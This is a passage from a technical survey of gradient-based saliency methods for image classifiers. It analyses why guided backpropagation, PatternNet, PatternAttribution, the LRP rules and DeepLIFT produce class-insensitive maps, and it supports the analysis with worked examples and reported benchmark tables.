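If discarding the sign of relevance causes the class-insensitivity, restoring the sign should reduce it. In *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) compared three rules on VGG-16 with versions that let negative values through. For guided backpropagation, this version is the gradient, and for the z⁺ rule, it is the z-rule. The modified RectGrad keeps a value when $|h_i r_i|$ exceeds the threshold.

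They first measured the correlation between the maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes of the same photograph. They computed it on HOG features, which summarise edge directions in small regions.

They also used a pointing game on photographs that contain several kinds of object. A map scores a hit if its brightest point falls on the object it is meant to explain. In a restricted version, they used the map for the top class for every object. If accuracy hardly drops, the maps for different classes point to the same place.

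| Rule | Correlation between classes | Pointing accuracy | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| Gradient | 0.44 | 52.7% | 45.1% |
| RectGrad | 0.99 | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| RectGrad with both signs | 0.72 | 59.5% | 53.8% |
| z⁺ rule | 0.99 | 50.6% | 50.0% |
| z-rule | 0.59 | 51.1% | 44.2% |

In all three pairs, restoring the negative values lowers the correlation and widens the gap between the two pointing games. The RectGrad pair is especially informative because both versions use a threshold and differ only in how they treat the sign.

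The gaps for the signed rules are still modest, at 6 to 8 percentage points. Khakzar and colleagues also report that for many photographs the signed maps looked much the same for different classes. By comparison, Grad-CAM, which weights each channel of the last convolutional layer by its average gradient and sums the channels, fell from 74.1% to 48.9%. Negative values seem necessary for class-specific maps in these methods, but they are not enough.

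Discarding signs can also make maps less class-specific without a long backward pass. When Khakzar and colleagues took absolute values before Grad-CAM's sum over the channels, the correlation between the maps for the two classes rose from 0.03 to 0.69. This change involves a single layer, so a chain of matrices or a build-up of alignment can't explain it. Signed contributions from different channels can cancel for one class and not for another, and taking absolute values prevents this cancellation.

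### How rectification alone aligns relevance

The same effect occurs in the backward pass, and it doesn't require the input. Take two relevance vectors with cosine $\rho$ and send both through a wide layer of independent zero-mean Gaussian weights. The multiplication leaves their cosine nearly unchanged. Rectification then makes all entries non-negative, which gives both vectors a common positive mean and raises the cosine to

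$$f(\rho) = \frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\,(\pi - \arccos \rho)}{\pi}$$

Two unrelated vectors start at $\rho = 0$. Applying the formula repeatedly gives:

| Rectifications | Cosine |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.92 |

This describes DeconvNet without max-pooling in a random network, where the maps do not depend on the input. Two classes can therefore get increasingly similar maps even though neither map resembles the photograph. The gap between the cosine and 1 eventually shrinks like $1/n^2$ over $n$ layers, much more slowly than the exponential convergence in a non-negative chain. VGG-16 has fifteen ReLU layers, and a cosine of 0.92 still leaves an angle of 23 degrees.

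A starting vector and its opposite have a cosine of 0 after the first rectification, then approach each other like any two unrelated vectors. In a rank-one chain, reversing the starting vector would only reverse the sign of the map.

Trained networks align relevance more than this calculation predicts. Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and RectGrad all reached a median cosine of at least 0.99 in the CSC test. The forward masks or pooling switches pull relevance towards the activations, which probably explains part of the difference, and trained weights that don't average to zero could explain more. In practice, these maps can be about as class-insensitive as those of a rank-one chain, but rectification doesn't guarantee this for every set of weights.

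## Signal directions: PatternNet and PatternAttribution

PatternNet and PatternAttribution keep negative relevance and don't rectify the backward signal, so neither the theorem on non-negative chains nor the analysis of rectified gradients applies to them. Yet both converged in the CSC measurements. In a trained network, many of the signal directions they use are similar, partly because a layer's inputs vary much more in some directions than in others.

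### Why a weight vector need not point at the signal

Suppose a neuron's two inputs contain a signal $s$ and an unrelated distractor $d$:

$$x = s\,(1, 0) + d\,(1, 1)$$

The first input is $s + d$ and the second is $d$. With weights $w = (1, -1)$, the neuron outputs $s + d - d = s$, which is the signal. The gradient is $(1, -1)$, which gives both inputs scores of equal magnitude. But the second input contains no signal and only cancels the distractor $d$. The signal direction is $(1, 0)$, because this is how the inputs change when $s$ rises by one and $d$ stays the same.

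This example comes from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013). The inputs could be recordings of brain activity from two sensors, with a heartbeat as the distractor. A surgeon who assumed that large classifier weights show where a brain function is located could cut in the wrong place.

In another of their examples, the uninformative input even gets the larger weight. The two classes have means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the mean of the first input differs, but the noise in the two inputs is correlated. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). Its output correlates with the class at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first input alone and 0.04 for the second. The signal direction is again (1, 0).

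### Estimating the direction

Kindermans and colleagues applied this idea to every neuron in a deep network. For a neuron with weighted sum $y = w^T x$, they estimate the signal direction, or pattern, as

$$a = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(x, y)}{w^T \operatorname{cov}(x, y)}$$

The numerator contains the covariance of each input with $y$, and the denominator is the variance of $y$. Each entry of $a$ is therefore the slope of the line that best predicts the corresponding input from $y$. Dividing by the variance also ensures that $w^T a = 1$, so adding $a$ to the inputs raises the output by one.

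If $s$ and $d$ are independent in the example above, the covariance is $(\operatorname{var}(s), 0)$ and the pattern is $(1, 0)$. If they are correlated, the pattern also includes some of the distractor, because the formula does not separate the signal from anything correlated with it.

A ReLU passes on only positive values, so Kindermans and colleagues also define a pattern for positive outputs:

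$$a_+ = \frac{\mathbb{E}_+[xy] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}{w^T\big(\mathbb{E}_+[xy] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]\big)}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_+$ is the average over the inputs for which $y$ is positive, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all inputs.

### The two backward rules

Let $A_l$ be the matrix whose rows are the patterns of layer $l$. The rules are

$$r_{l-1} = A_l^T M_l\, r_l \quad \text{(PatternNet)}, \qquad r_{l-1} = (W_l \odot A_l)^T M_l\, r_l \quad \text{(PatternAttribution)}$$

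where $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and $M_l$ is the forward mask. PatternNet is meant to show the signal that an output responds to, and PatternAttribution how much each input contributes to that output.

Sixt and colleagues write both rules without $M_l$, but the original method includes it. Kindermans and colleagues specify that an inactive neuron passes nothing down, as in the gradient. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (Alber, 2019) prints a matching implementation for iNNvestigate, the software library that Sixt and colleagues used. This code sets the backward signal to zero wherever the layer's output is not positive, then applies the patterns. The PatternAttribution code keeps this step and changes only the matrix.

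### One step of power iteration

Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of a layer's inputs. Because $\operatorname{cov}(x, w^T x) = \Sigma w$, the pattern of neuron $i$ is

$$a_i = \frac{\Sigma w_i}{w_i^T \Sigma w_i}$$

Sixt and colleagues point out that this resembles power iteration, which finds the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a vector by a matrix and rescaling the result. Each multiplication stretches the component along that eigenvector more than the others, so almost every starting vector ends up pointing along it. For a covariance matrix, this eigenvector is the direction in which the inputs vary most. A pattern is the result of one step of power iteration, starting from the weight vector.

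Suppose the covariance matrix is diag(9, 1), so the first input has nine times the variance of the second. Take two neurons with the orthogonal weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). Multiplying by the covariance matrix gives (9, 1) and (9, −1), and rescaling gives the patterns (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.1), which have a cosine of 0.98. The two singular values of the weight matrix are equal, but the first singular value of the pattern matrix is nine times the second.

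Sixt and colleagues found that for almost all the pattern matrices in VGG-16, the first singular value was more than six times the second. If a ratio of six multiplied perfectly over sixteen layers, the second direction would be about three trillion times weaker than the first.

A large ratio in each layer doesn't guarantee this. The matrices diag(6, 1) and diag(1, 6) both have a ratio of six, but their product is six times the identity, which has a ratio of one. The direction that one matrix stretches most must also be the one that the next matrix stretches most.

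There is some reason to expect this in PatternNet. If a layer's inputs vary mostly along a direction $u$, its outputs before the ReLU vary mostly along $W_l u$. If the neurons also have similar variances, the matrix $A_l^T$ responds most strongly to relevance along roughly that same direction. ReLUs complicate this argument, so the CSC measurements are better evidence that the layers align in practice.

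### Variance, signs and the mean

The patterns (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.1) are nearly parallel even though one has a negative entry, so patterns can align without a non-negative backward matrix.

Whitening the inputs, which makes them uncorrelated and gives them equal variance, removes the effect. The covariance matrix is then a multiple of the identity, and the formula for $a_i$ reduces to

$$a_i = \frac{w_i}{\lVert w_i \rVert^2}$$

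When the inputs have equal variance in every direction, the pattern is the rescaled weight vector, so orthogonal weights have orthogonal patterns. PatternNet then behaves like the gradient of a network with rescaled weights. The extra alignment in the example therefore comes from unequal variance.

For the positive-output patterns there is a complication. In their derivation, Sixt and colleagues average $y$ over only the inputs that activate the neuron, whereas Kindermans and colleagues average it over all inputs. The iNNvestigate code also averages over all inputs, as a copy in TimeXAIgroup's *Source code for signxai.tf_signxai.methods_impl.innvestigate.tools.pattern* shows. Writing $\Sigma_+$ for the covariance among activating inputs, the numerator of the original formula is

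$$\Sigma_+ w + \big(\mathbb{E}_+[y] - \mathbb{E}[y]\big)\, \mathbb{E}_+[x]$$

The derivation by Sixt and colleagues contains only the first term. The second term adds a non-negative multiple of the average activating input. Hidden-layer activations are also non-negative, so these averages are likely to be similar for different neurons, and the second term makes the neurons' patterns more similar.

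This can happen even when all variances are equal. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with identity covariance and a mean $\mu$ of length 2, and two neurons have unit weight vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$ that are orthogonal to each other and to $\mu$. The formula that Sixt and colleagues derive gives the weight vectors themselves as the patterns, so their cosine is 0. The original formula gives the patterns $w_i + 0.8\,\mu$, whose cosine is 0.72.

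For Gaussian inputs, whitening therefore removes the extra alignment from the original patterns only if it also centres the inputs on zero. The ratio of six in VGG-16 probably comes from both unequal variance and non-zero means, so power iteration may explain only part of it.

### Is one signal direction a fault?

Two outputs can have different signal directions, and applying patterns layer by layer can erase the difference. Sixt and colleagues remark that convergence to a single direction might be desirable for PatternNet, because its purpose is to recover the signal. That would be reasonable if all outputs responded to the same signal.

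For instance, suppose that $s$ and $d$ in the example have variances 1 and 9, and that a linear network has two outputs, $x_1 - x_2 = s$ and $x_2 = d$. Their patterns are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which is correct.

Now insert a layer of two neurons that copy the inputs, without a ReLU. The network still computes the same outputs, but PatternNet also has to apply the patterns of the copying neurons. For the first, the pattern is (10, 9)/10 = (1, 0.9), and for the second it is (1, 1). Scaled so that the first entry is 1, the maps become:

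| Copying layers | Map for output $s$ | Map for output $d$ | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.71 |
| 1 | (1, 0.9) | (1, 0.95) | 0.9996 |
| 2 | (1, 0.947) | (1, 0.949) | above 0.999999 |

A single copying layer makes the two maps almost identical, although the outputs are statistically independent. The shared direction is also close to the distractor's direction (1, 1), which the pattern for the first output was supposed to exclude. It is close because the first copying neuron has the value $s + d$, and most of the variation in that value comes from the distractor.

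In a linear network, the layer-by-layer map equals the pattern of the whole network if the neurons within each hidden layer are uncorrelated. If they are correlated, each layer gives further weight to the directions of high variance, so the map may show what varies most in the data, whether or not it matters for the chosen output.

PatternNet's maps may still be useful as pictures of what a network's inputs have in common, though not as explanations of a class score. Alber displays them as images instead of heat maps because PatternNet is designed to reproduce a signal, not to divide up a score.

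### PatternAttribution

PatternAttribution handles the copying layer correctly. Multiplying each copying neuron's pattern by its weights gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the layer passes relevance down unchanged. The maps for $s$ and $d$ stay at (1, 0) and (0, 1) for any number of copying layers.

Because $w^T a = 1$, each neuron's shares sum to one, so the rule conserves relevance as long as every neuron is active. Unlike the z⁺ rule, however, it can assign relevance to an inactive neuron. The forward mask sets that relevance to zero, so the total is no longer conserved.

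Conservation guaranteed that differences between relevance vectors could not grow under the z⁺ rule, but only because its matrices are non-negative. PatternAttribution's shares can be negative. Suppose the signal appears in both inputs, so that $x = s\,(2, 1) + d\,(1, 1)$:

| Weights | Output | Pattern | Weights times pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | $s$ | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| (−1, 2) | $d$ | (1, 1) | (−1, 2) |

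The shares in each row of the last column sum to one, but the contraction coefficient is 3. The layer triples a difference of (1, −1) between two relevance vectors to (3, −3). The patterns have a cosine of 0.95, while the vectors that PatternAttribution uses have a cosine of −0.8.

Rank-one convergence can also occur when differences grow. If three layers in a row had this backward matrix, the maps for the two neurons would be (14, −13) and (−13, 14), which are nearly the same map with opposite signs. Sixt and colleagues saw the sign of a PatternAttribution map flip in this way when they randomised the last dense layer.

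Convergence is easier to establish when a layer's inputs are uncorrelated. With variances $\sigma_j^2$ and the covariance formula for the patterns, neuron $i$ assigns to its input $j$ the share

$$\frac{w_{ij}^2\, \sigma_j^2}{\sum_m w_{im}^2\, \sigma_m^2}$$

For uncorrelated inputs, PatternAttribution's backward weights can't be negative, because they depend on the square of each forward weight. For inputs with covariance diag(9, 1), the orthogonal weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) both give (0.9, 0.1), so a single layer makes the two maps identical. Whitening the inputs separates the patterns that PatternNet uses, but it gives PatternAttribution the backward weights (0.5, 0.5) for both neurons, so its backward matrix is still non-negative and, in this example, still has rank one.

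For wide layers with random Gaussian weights and whitened inputs, a chain of such matrices converges about as fast as the clipped Gaussian chains described earlier. Correlated inputs allow negative shares, which may be one reason PatternAttribution converged more slowly than the z⁺ rule in trained networks.

Sixt and colleagues could not prove that PatternAttribution must converge, because known results on entrywise products don't constrain the singular values enough. They measured the singular values instead, treating each 3×3 kernel as a set of 1×1 kernels. The first singular value stood out much more for $W_l \odot A_l$ than for the weights alone. They also combined the singular values and directions of neighbouring layers to account for how well the layers align. The ratio of the first two singular values then shrank for the plain weights but grew in some layers for PatternAttribution.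 They acknowledge that they analysed only one set of pattern matrices, so other training data or another trained network could give different results.

### Where the image enters

The software estimates the patterns from the training data and then keeps them fixed for every image. PatternNet's full map for output $k$ is

$$A_1^T M_1\, A_2^T M_2 \cdots A_n^T M_n\, v_k$$

In Alber's implementation, layers without weights use the ordinary gradient, so max-pooling layers also contribute their switches. Only the starting value, the masks and the switches in the backward pass depend on the image. Without the masks and switches, as in the formula of Sixt and colleagues applied to a network with no max-pooling, every image would get the same map for a given class. The same applies to PatternAttribution.

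The masks can't do much if the patterns are nearly parallel. Suppose the hidden neurons with patterns (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.1) both receive a relevance of 1. The map depends on which of them are active:

| Active neurons | Gradient | PatternNet |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) |
| Only the first | (1, 1) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Only the second | (1, −1) | (0.9, −0.1) |

When the mask changes, the gradient can turn by 90 degrees, but the PatternNet map turns by at most 13 degrees. The mask can have a larger effect if the two relevances have opposite signs and nearly cancel. Without such cancellation, near-parallel patterns in the first layer make a dense network's map almost independent of both the class and the input.

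In a convolutional network, each position has its own masks and switches, but all positions share the same patterns. The masks and switches change how much relevance each position receives, so two photographs can get different saliency maps even if the direction at each position is always the same.

### A separate pattern for each image

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) write in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* that PatternNet and PatternAttribution have shown weaknesses on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark with non-linear tasks and suppressors. A suppressor is an input that helps a prediction without containing the signal, like $x_2$ in the example at the start of this section. Their method, PatternLocal, computes a new pattern for every image.

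PatternLocal first fits a linear model to the network's behaviour near the image, using a method such as LIME, which varies parts of the image and records how the output changes. It then computes the covariance between the inputs and the linear model's output over the training data, giving more weight to examples that resemble the image. For high-dimensional data, it can use groups of pixels instead of individual ones. PatternNet repeats the covariance step in each layer, but PatternLocal applies it only once because its linear model approximates the whole network.

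XAI-TRIS contains 64×64 images with known shapes hidden in noise. PatternLocal beat all the other methods tested on most of the dataset's non-linear tasks. But when the shapes moved and rotated in spatially correlated noise, two simple edge filters that don't use the network did as well or better. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute this to the shapes' sharp edges. In their example brain scans with artificial lesions, the edge filters failed.

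Using only nearby examples creates a new problem. Gjølbye and colleagues analyse three inputs $(s_1 + d,\; s_2 - d,\; d)$ whose class is the sign of $s_1 s_2$, so the third input is a suppressor. They conclude that PatternLocal gives this suppressor a score of exactly zero for any weighting that depends only on distance. However, their calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, which is correct only if the weighting is broad enough to count all examples equally.

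A narrow weighting selects examples that vary about equally in every direction, as if the inputs were whitened, so the pattern approaches the weight vector. Suppose $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$ are Gaussian with variance 1, and the weighting is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. At a point where $s_1 = 0$ and $s_2 = 1$, the gradient is proportional to (1, 0, −1) and the pattern to (5, 1, −2). The suppressor's score falls from 100% to 40% of the first input's score. A broader weighting would reduce it further but make the pattern less specific to the image.

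PatternLocal also needs enough similar training examples whose features appear in corresponding places. Gjølbye and colleagues consider this realistic for standardised medical scans, but warn that it may not hold for natural photographs, which Kindermans and colleagues used to test PatternNet.

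## What negative relevance changes

The contraction argument for the z⁺ rule relied on backward matrices whose columns sum to one and whose entries are never negative. Columns that sum to one don't guarantee contraction if some entries are negative. For example, suppose the two neurons in a layer receive contributions of (3, −1) and (−2, 7). If each neuron shares its relevance in proportion to all its contributions, negative ones included, the backward matrix $S$ has columns (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.4, 1.4).

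Both columns sum to one, so the layer conserves relevance. But half the L1 distance between them is 1.9, so the bound no longer forces differences between outputs to shrink. With this matrix they grow, because $S$ turns (1, −1) into (1.9, −1.9). If every layer has the matrix $S$, the two backward passes develop as follows:

| Layers | Started from (1, 0) | Started from (0, 1) | Half the L1 distance | Cosine |
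|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.50, −0.50) | (−0.40, 1.40) | 1.9 | −0.56 |
| 2 | (2.45, −1.45) | (−1.16, 2.16) | 3.6 | −0.86 |
| 3 | (4.25, −3.25) | (−2.60, 3.60) | 6.9 | −0.96 |
| 6 | (26.6, −25.6) | (−20.5, 21.5) | 47 | −0.999 |

The total is 1 in every case, but the positive and negative amounts that add up to it keep growing. After six layers, the two maps are almost identical except for their opposite signs. With only two neurons, a difference whose entries sum to zero must point along (1, −1), so growth in that direction eventually dominates both maps. A layer of 512 neurons has 511 independent directions for such differences, and one of them dominates only if the layers repeatedly stretch it more than the others. Negative relevance therefore removes the guarantee of convergence without ensuring that different outputs get different maps.

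### LRP-z and its noisy maps

The matrix $S$ follows the z-rule of LRP, which uses the share

$$\frac{w_{ji} h_i}{\sum_m w_{jm} h_m}$$

In a ReLU network without biases, this rule gives the gradient times the input. At the output, the relevance is the class score times 1, which has the form $h_j g_j$, where $g_j$ is the derivative of the explained output with respect to $h_j$. If the relevance of each neuron $j$ in a layer has this form, each active neuron passes $w_{ji} h_i g_j$ to input $i$, because the denominator equals $h_j$ and cancels. Summing over the active neurons gives $h_i$ times the derivative with respect to $h_i$, so the relevance has the same form one layer down.

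In the small network from the first section, the z-rule maps at the input (1, 2) are (−1, 10) for output 1 and (−8, 10) for output 2. Each map sums to its output's score, 9 for output 1 and 2 for output 2. The two maps have different directions, whereas the z⁺ rule gave both outputs the direction (0.2, 0.8).

A single layer's shares can be very large. Contributions of 100 and −99 sum to 1, so their shares are also 100 and −99. But a neuron whose contributions nearly cancel has a small activation, so it usually receives little relevance to pass on. The contraction coefficient of one layer is therefore a poor guide to the whole z-rule chain.

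Keeping every contribution makes the maps noisier. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, report that the z-rule works well in shallow networks but gives overly complex maps in deeper ones. They attribute this to gradient shattering, in which a deep network's gradient changes so abruptly between nearby inputs that it resembles noise.

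They also measured how much of a map's positive relevance falls inside the bounding box of the labelled object:

| Rule | Pascal VOC, CaffeNet | ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| z-rule | 0.480 | 0.632 |
| z⁺ rule | 0.403 | 0.699 |
| Uniform map | 0.322 | 0.547 |

The z-rule does better than the z⁺ rule on Pascal VOC but worse on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute its weaker result on ImageNet to VGG-16's greater depth. The datasets also differ. Pascal VOC photographs can contain several labelled classes, so a map that marks every object scores badly. ImageNet photographs have one labelled class each, so class-insensitivity lowers the score only a little and noise matters more.

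### Why LRP-αβ can still converge

LRP-αβ was meant to combine cleaner maps with some negative relevance. It divides the positive and negative contributions by separate totals:

$$\alpha\, \frac{\max(0,\; w_{ji} h_i)}{\sum_m \max(0,\; w_{jm} h_m)} \;-\; \beta\, \frac{\max(0,\; -w_{ji} h_i)}{\sum_m \max(0,\; -w_{jm} h_m)}, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

The αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0 is the z⁺ rule. The most common setting with negative relevance is α = 2 and β = 1. If a neuron has contributions of both signs, the shares of relevance it passes to its inputs sum to one.

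Under LRP-αβ, the negative shares always total −β, however strong the negative contributions are. In the small network, output 1 receives contributions of 10 and −1 from the hidden neurons, and output 2 receives 5 and −3. The z-rule gives shares of (1.11, −0.11) and (2.5, −1.5), because the second hidden neuron counts much more heavily against output 2 than against output 1. LRP-αβ gives (α, −β) for both outputs, so their maps have the same direction for any choice of α and β, even though the rule passes down negative relevance.

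In effect, the z-rule sets α and β separately for each neuron: 10/9 and 1/9 for output 1, and 5/2 and 3/2 for output 2. Fixing α and β for the whole network discards the balance between evidence for and against each neuron's activation.

### How the width of a layer matters

In a wide layer, LRP-αβ still distinguishes neurons by which inputs contribute positively and which negatively. A rough calculation, not taken from the papers discussed here, gives an estimate of how much of that difference remains.

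Suppose each neuron receives $N$ independent contributions with random signs, whose sizes follow a half-normal distribution (the absolute value of a Gaussian). The positive contributions add up to about $\frac{N}{2}\sqrt{2/\pi}$, and so do the sizes of the negative ones. Dividing by these totals gives backward entries with

$$\text{mean } \frac{1}{N}, \qquad \text{variance } \frac{\pi(\alpha^2+\beta^2) - 1}{N^2}$$

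Now apply the layer to the difference between two relevance vectors with equal totals. The part of the matrix that comes from the mean cancels, because the entries of the difference sum to zero. The random part gives each of the $N$ inputs a value whose variance is the variance above times the squared length of the difference. Each layer therefore multiplies the length of the difference by about

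$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi(\alpha^2+\beta^2) - 1}{N}}$$

| α, β | Factor for N = 64 | Factor for N = 512 | Left after ten layers with N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.18 | 0.065 | 10⁻¹² |
| 2, 1 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5, 4 | 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.001 |

When the factor is below one, the two vectors' shared part keeps roughly the same length while their difference shrinks, so their directions converge. When it is above one, their difference grows about as fast as the vectors do, and their directions stay apart. For α = 5 and β = 4, the factor equals one at about 128 contributions. So α = 2 and β = 1 should slow convergence in wide layers but not stop it.

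Sixt and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated products of random matrices with the positive entries scaled by α and the negative ones by β. The chains still converged when β was below 4. Because the columns of these matrices don't need to sum to one, the estimate uses $\pi(\alpha^2+\beta^2)/(\alpha-\beta)^2$ instead of $\pi(\alpha^2+\beta^2)$. If α was 5, as in the setting they tested next, the estimated boundary is β = 4 for a width of 128 and just under 4.5 for a width of 512.

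Their measurements on trained networks follow the same order. LRP-αβ converged with α = 2 and β = 1. With α = 5 and β = 4, it still converged considerably on ResNet-50, whose widest layers have 2,048 channels. It converged less strongly on VGG-16, where the maps were also noisier.

However, the estimate predicts too much convergence for VGG-16. With the network's nominal widths, it predicts almost no difference between two maps, even for α = 5 and β = 4. One possible reason is that many neurons are inactive and a few large contributions dominate the rest, which lowers the effective $N$. With 50 contributions instead of 512, the three factors would be 0.21, 0.54 and 1.6, which would separate the last setting from the others.

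### The value bounds for LRP-β

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, study the same rule under the name LRP-β, with α = 1 + β. They start from non-negative relevance that sums to one and prove that after $t$ layers the positive relevance totals at most

$$2^{t-1}(1+\beta)^t$$

and that for β = 0 the total stays between 0 and 1. These limits don't depend on the size of the weights. Binder and colleagues conclude that this explains why LRP maps change little when someone randomises the network's later weights.

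The bounds limit the size of the relevance but not its direction, so that conclusion doesn't follow. A single layer with backward columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) satisfies the bound for β = 0. Swapping the two neurons' weights also swaps their maps, which are orthogonal, and the bound still holds. The bounds also become very loose with depth. For β = 1 and sixteen layers, the limit on the positive relevance is about 2 billion.

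The "convergence" in their title is also of a different kind. They average the maps for many randomly altered copies of one image, such as copies with different colours, and bound how far that average is from its expected value. The error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of copies. The average can converge whether or not the maps for two classes have the same direction.

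The 2026 conference supplement to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* reports tests on three networks with 1,000 ImageNet images. The tests removed the parts of each image that the map ranked highest and recorded how the class score fell. Maps with too high a β performed worse, so raising β until the chain stops converging can make the map a worse guide to what the network uses.

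### DeepLIFT's exchange between two streams

DeepLIFT was the only one of the modified methods to pass the tests of Sixt and colleagues. It separates positive and negative effects without fixing their balance. It compares each activation with its value for a reference input, such as an all-zero or blurred image, and passes down two relevance values, $r^+$ for increases over the reference and $r^-$ for decreases.

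Let $W_l^+$ contain only the positive weights of a layer and $W_l^-$ only the negative ones. For neurons whose activation is above the reference, the linear rule is

$$r^+_{l-1} = (W_l^+)^T r^+_l + (W_l^-)^T r^-_l$$

Increasing an input raises the neuron above if the weight between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. The rule therefore collects relevance through both positive and negative weights, and the two terms can cancel because $W_l^-$ contains negative entries.

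In the small network with an all-zero reference, both hidden activations are above the reference. If both streams start at 1 for the explained output, the hidden relevance is (2, −1) for output 1 and (1, −3) for output 2, the same as the gradient. Without the second term, it would be (2, 0) and (1, 0), which point in the same direction.

Sixt and colleagues tested this by removing the exchange, so that the positive stream used only $W_l^+$ and the negative stream only $W_l^-$. The positive stream is then a chain of non-negative matrices. The negative stream is too when its layers are grouped in pairs, because the product of two non-positive matrices is non-negative. The altered method was among the fastest to converge. The result is less clear on ResNet-50, where numerical instability made the cosine drop to zero in the layers nearest the input.

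This is good evidence that the exchange of signed relevance prevents convergence in DeepLIFT, because the ablation changes very little else. It also fits Sixt and colleagues' conclusion that negative relevance is crucial, though LRP-αβ shows that the amount of negative relevance has to reflect the network's own weights and activations.

### Composite rules

Kohlbrenner and colleagues also evaluated the composite rule mentioned earlier, which applies the z-rule in the dense layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers. The lowest layers can use a flat rule, which divides each neuron's relevance equally among its inputs.

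Kohlbrenner and colleagues claim better object localisation and better discrimination between classes. The table compares the z⁺ rule with a composite that uses z⁺ in the convolutions and has no flat layer. The scores are the share of positive relevance inside the box:

| Rule | VOC, all objects | VOC, small objects | ImageNet, all objects | ImageNet, small objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z⁺ rule throughout | 0.403 | 0.163 | 0.699 | 0.306 |
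| Composite | 0.539 | 0.306 | 0.690 | 0.347 |

The composite nearly doubles the score for small objects (those whose boxes cover at most a quarter of the image) on Pascal VOC, where other classes may occupy the rest of the photograph. On ImageNet, the gain for small objects is much smaller, and the overall score falls slightly. Better class discrimination would produce this pattern, because it matters most when there are several classes to tell apart.

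Such an improvement is compatible with the reply from Sixt and colleagues that the convolutions still converge. If the convolutional chain has converged locally, the map near position $p$ is approximately

$$s_p(k)\, c_p$$

where the dense layers determine the strength $s_p(k)$ for class $k$, and the fixed pattern $c_p$ comes from the image and the lower layers. Changing the class can move the emphasis from the dog to the cat, which is what a bounding box measures. It can't change which details within the cat stand out. Such a map can help a user who wants to know which animal the network responded to, but not one who wants to know whether the ears or the fur mattered.

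The effect of the flat rule depends on the layer. In a dense layer, it would give every neuron the same column, producing a rank-one matrix in a single step, so Kohlbrenner and colleagues call it unsuitable for dense layers. In a convolutional layer, it spreads relevance only over each neuron's small patch, so the map still shows the regions chosen by the dense layers, but blurred.

### Subtracting a second map

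Two other fixes are meant to remove what the maps for different classes have in common. Contrastive LRP, from Gu, Yang and Tresp, computes one z⁺ map for the chosen class and another for all other classes, divides each map by its sum, and subtracts the second from the first. It then sets negative values to zero.

Contrastive Excitation Backprop, from Zhang and colleagues, changes the backward rule at the final dense layer. It computes the z⁺ shares for the chosen class twice, once with the ordinary weights and once with the weights negated, and passes down the difference. Inputs to that layer get positive relevance if they support the class and negative relevance if they oppose it. The layers below use the ordinary z⁺ rule.

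Both methods are presented as more class-sensitive, and both create relevance that sums to zero. A fully converged z⁺ chain multiplies its fixed map $c$ by the total relevance, so here the common map disappears, leaving only what convergence has not yet erased. This remainder can be class-specific, but it shrinks with every layer. By the estimate above, six layers with $N = 512$ reduce it to about 10⁻⁷ of the common map, close to single-precision rounding error, but rescaling the map for display hides how small it is.

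Neither repair gives the two outputs of the small network different maps. Their z⁺ maps are identical, so contrastive LRP returns zero everywhere. Contrastive Excitation Backprop assigns the hidden layer relevance (1, −1) for both outputs, so both get the map (−0.8, 0.8). The final layer now passes down negative relevance, but that relevance still doesn't reflect how strongly each hidden neuron opposes each output.

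Sixt and colleagues accept that contrastive Excitation Backprop increases class sensitivity, but they point out that the rule's form would make the maps insensitive again in a network with more dense layers. For contrastive LRP, they report results similar to the cat and dog maps in the first section, which differed only faintly.

### Two streams without negative weights

Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, take the opposite approach and remove negative weights altogether. They rewrite a trained ReLU network as the difference between two networks with only non-negative weights, which leaves its outputs unchanged. Each activation becomes a pair, $a^+$ and $a^-$, whose difference is the original activation. With $|W^-|$ for the sizes of the negative weights, a layer without biases computes

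$$z^+ = W^+ a^+ + |W^-|\, a^-, \qquad z^- = |W^-|\, a^+ + W^+ a^-$$

The ReLU then becomes $a^+ = \max(z^+, z^-)$ and $a^- = z^-$, because $\max(p - q,\, 0) = \max(p, q) - q$.

These streams exchange values as DeepLIFT's do, but nothing cancels within either stream. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the original layer, $z^+ - z^- = W(a^+ - a^-)$. Adding them gives $z^+ + z^- = |W|(a^+ + a^-)$, the layer with each weight replaced by its absolute value. The original signal is therefore the difference between two much larger numbers. Without stabilisation, Zimmermann and Loho saw activations of around 10¹⁸ in the later layers of VGG-16.

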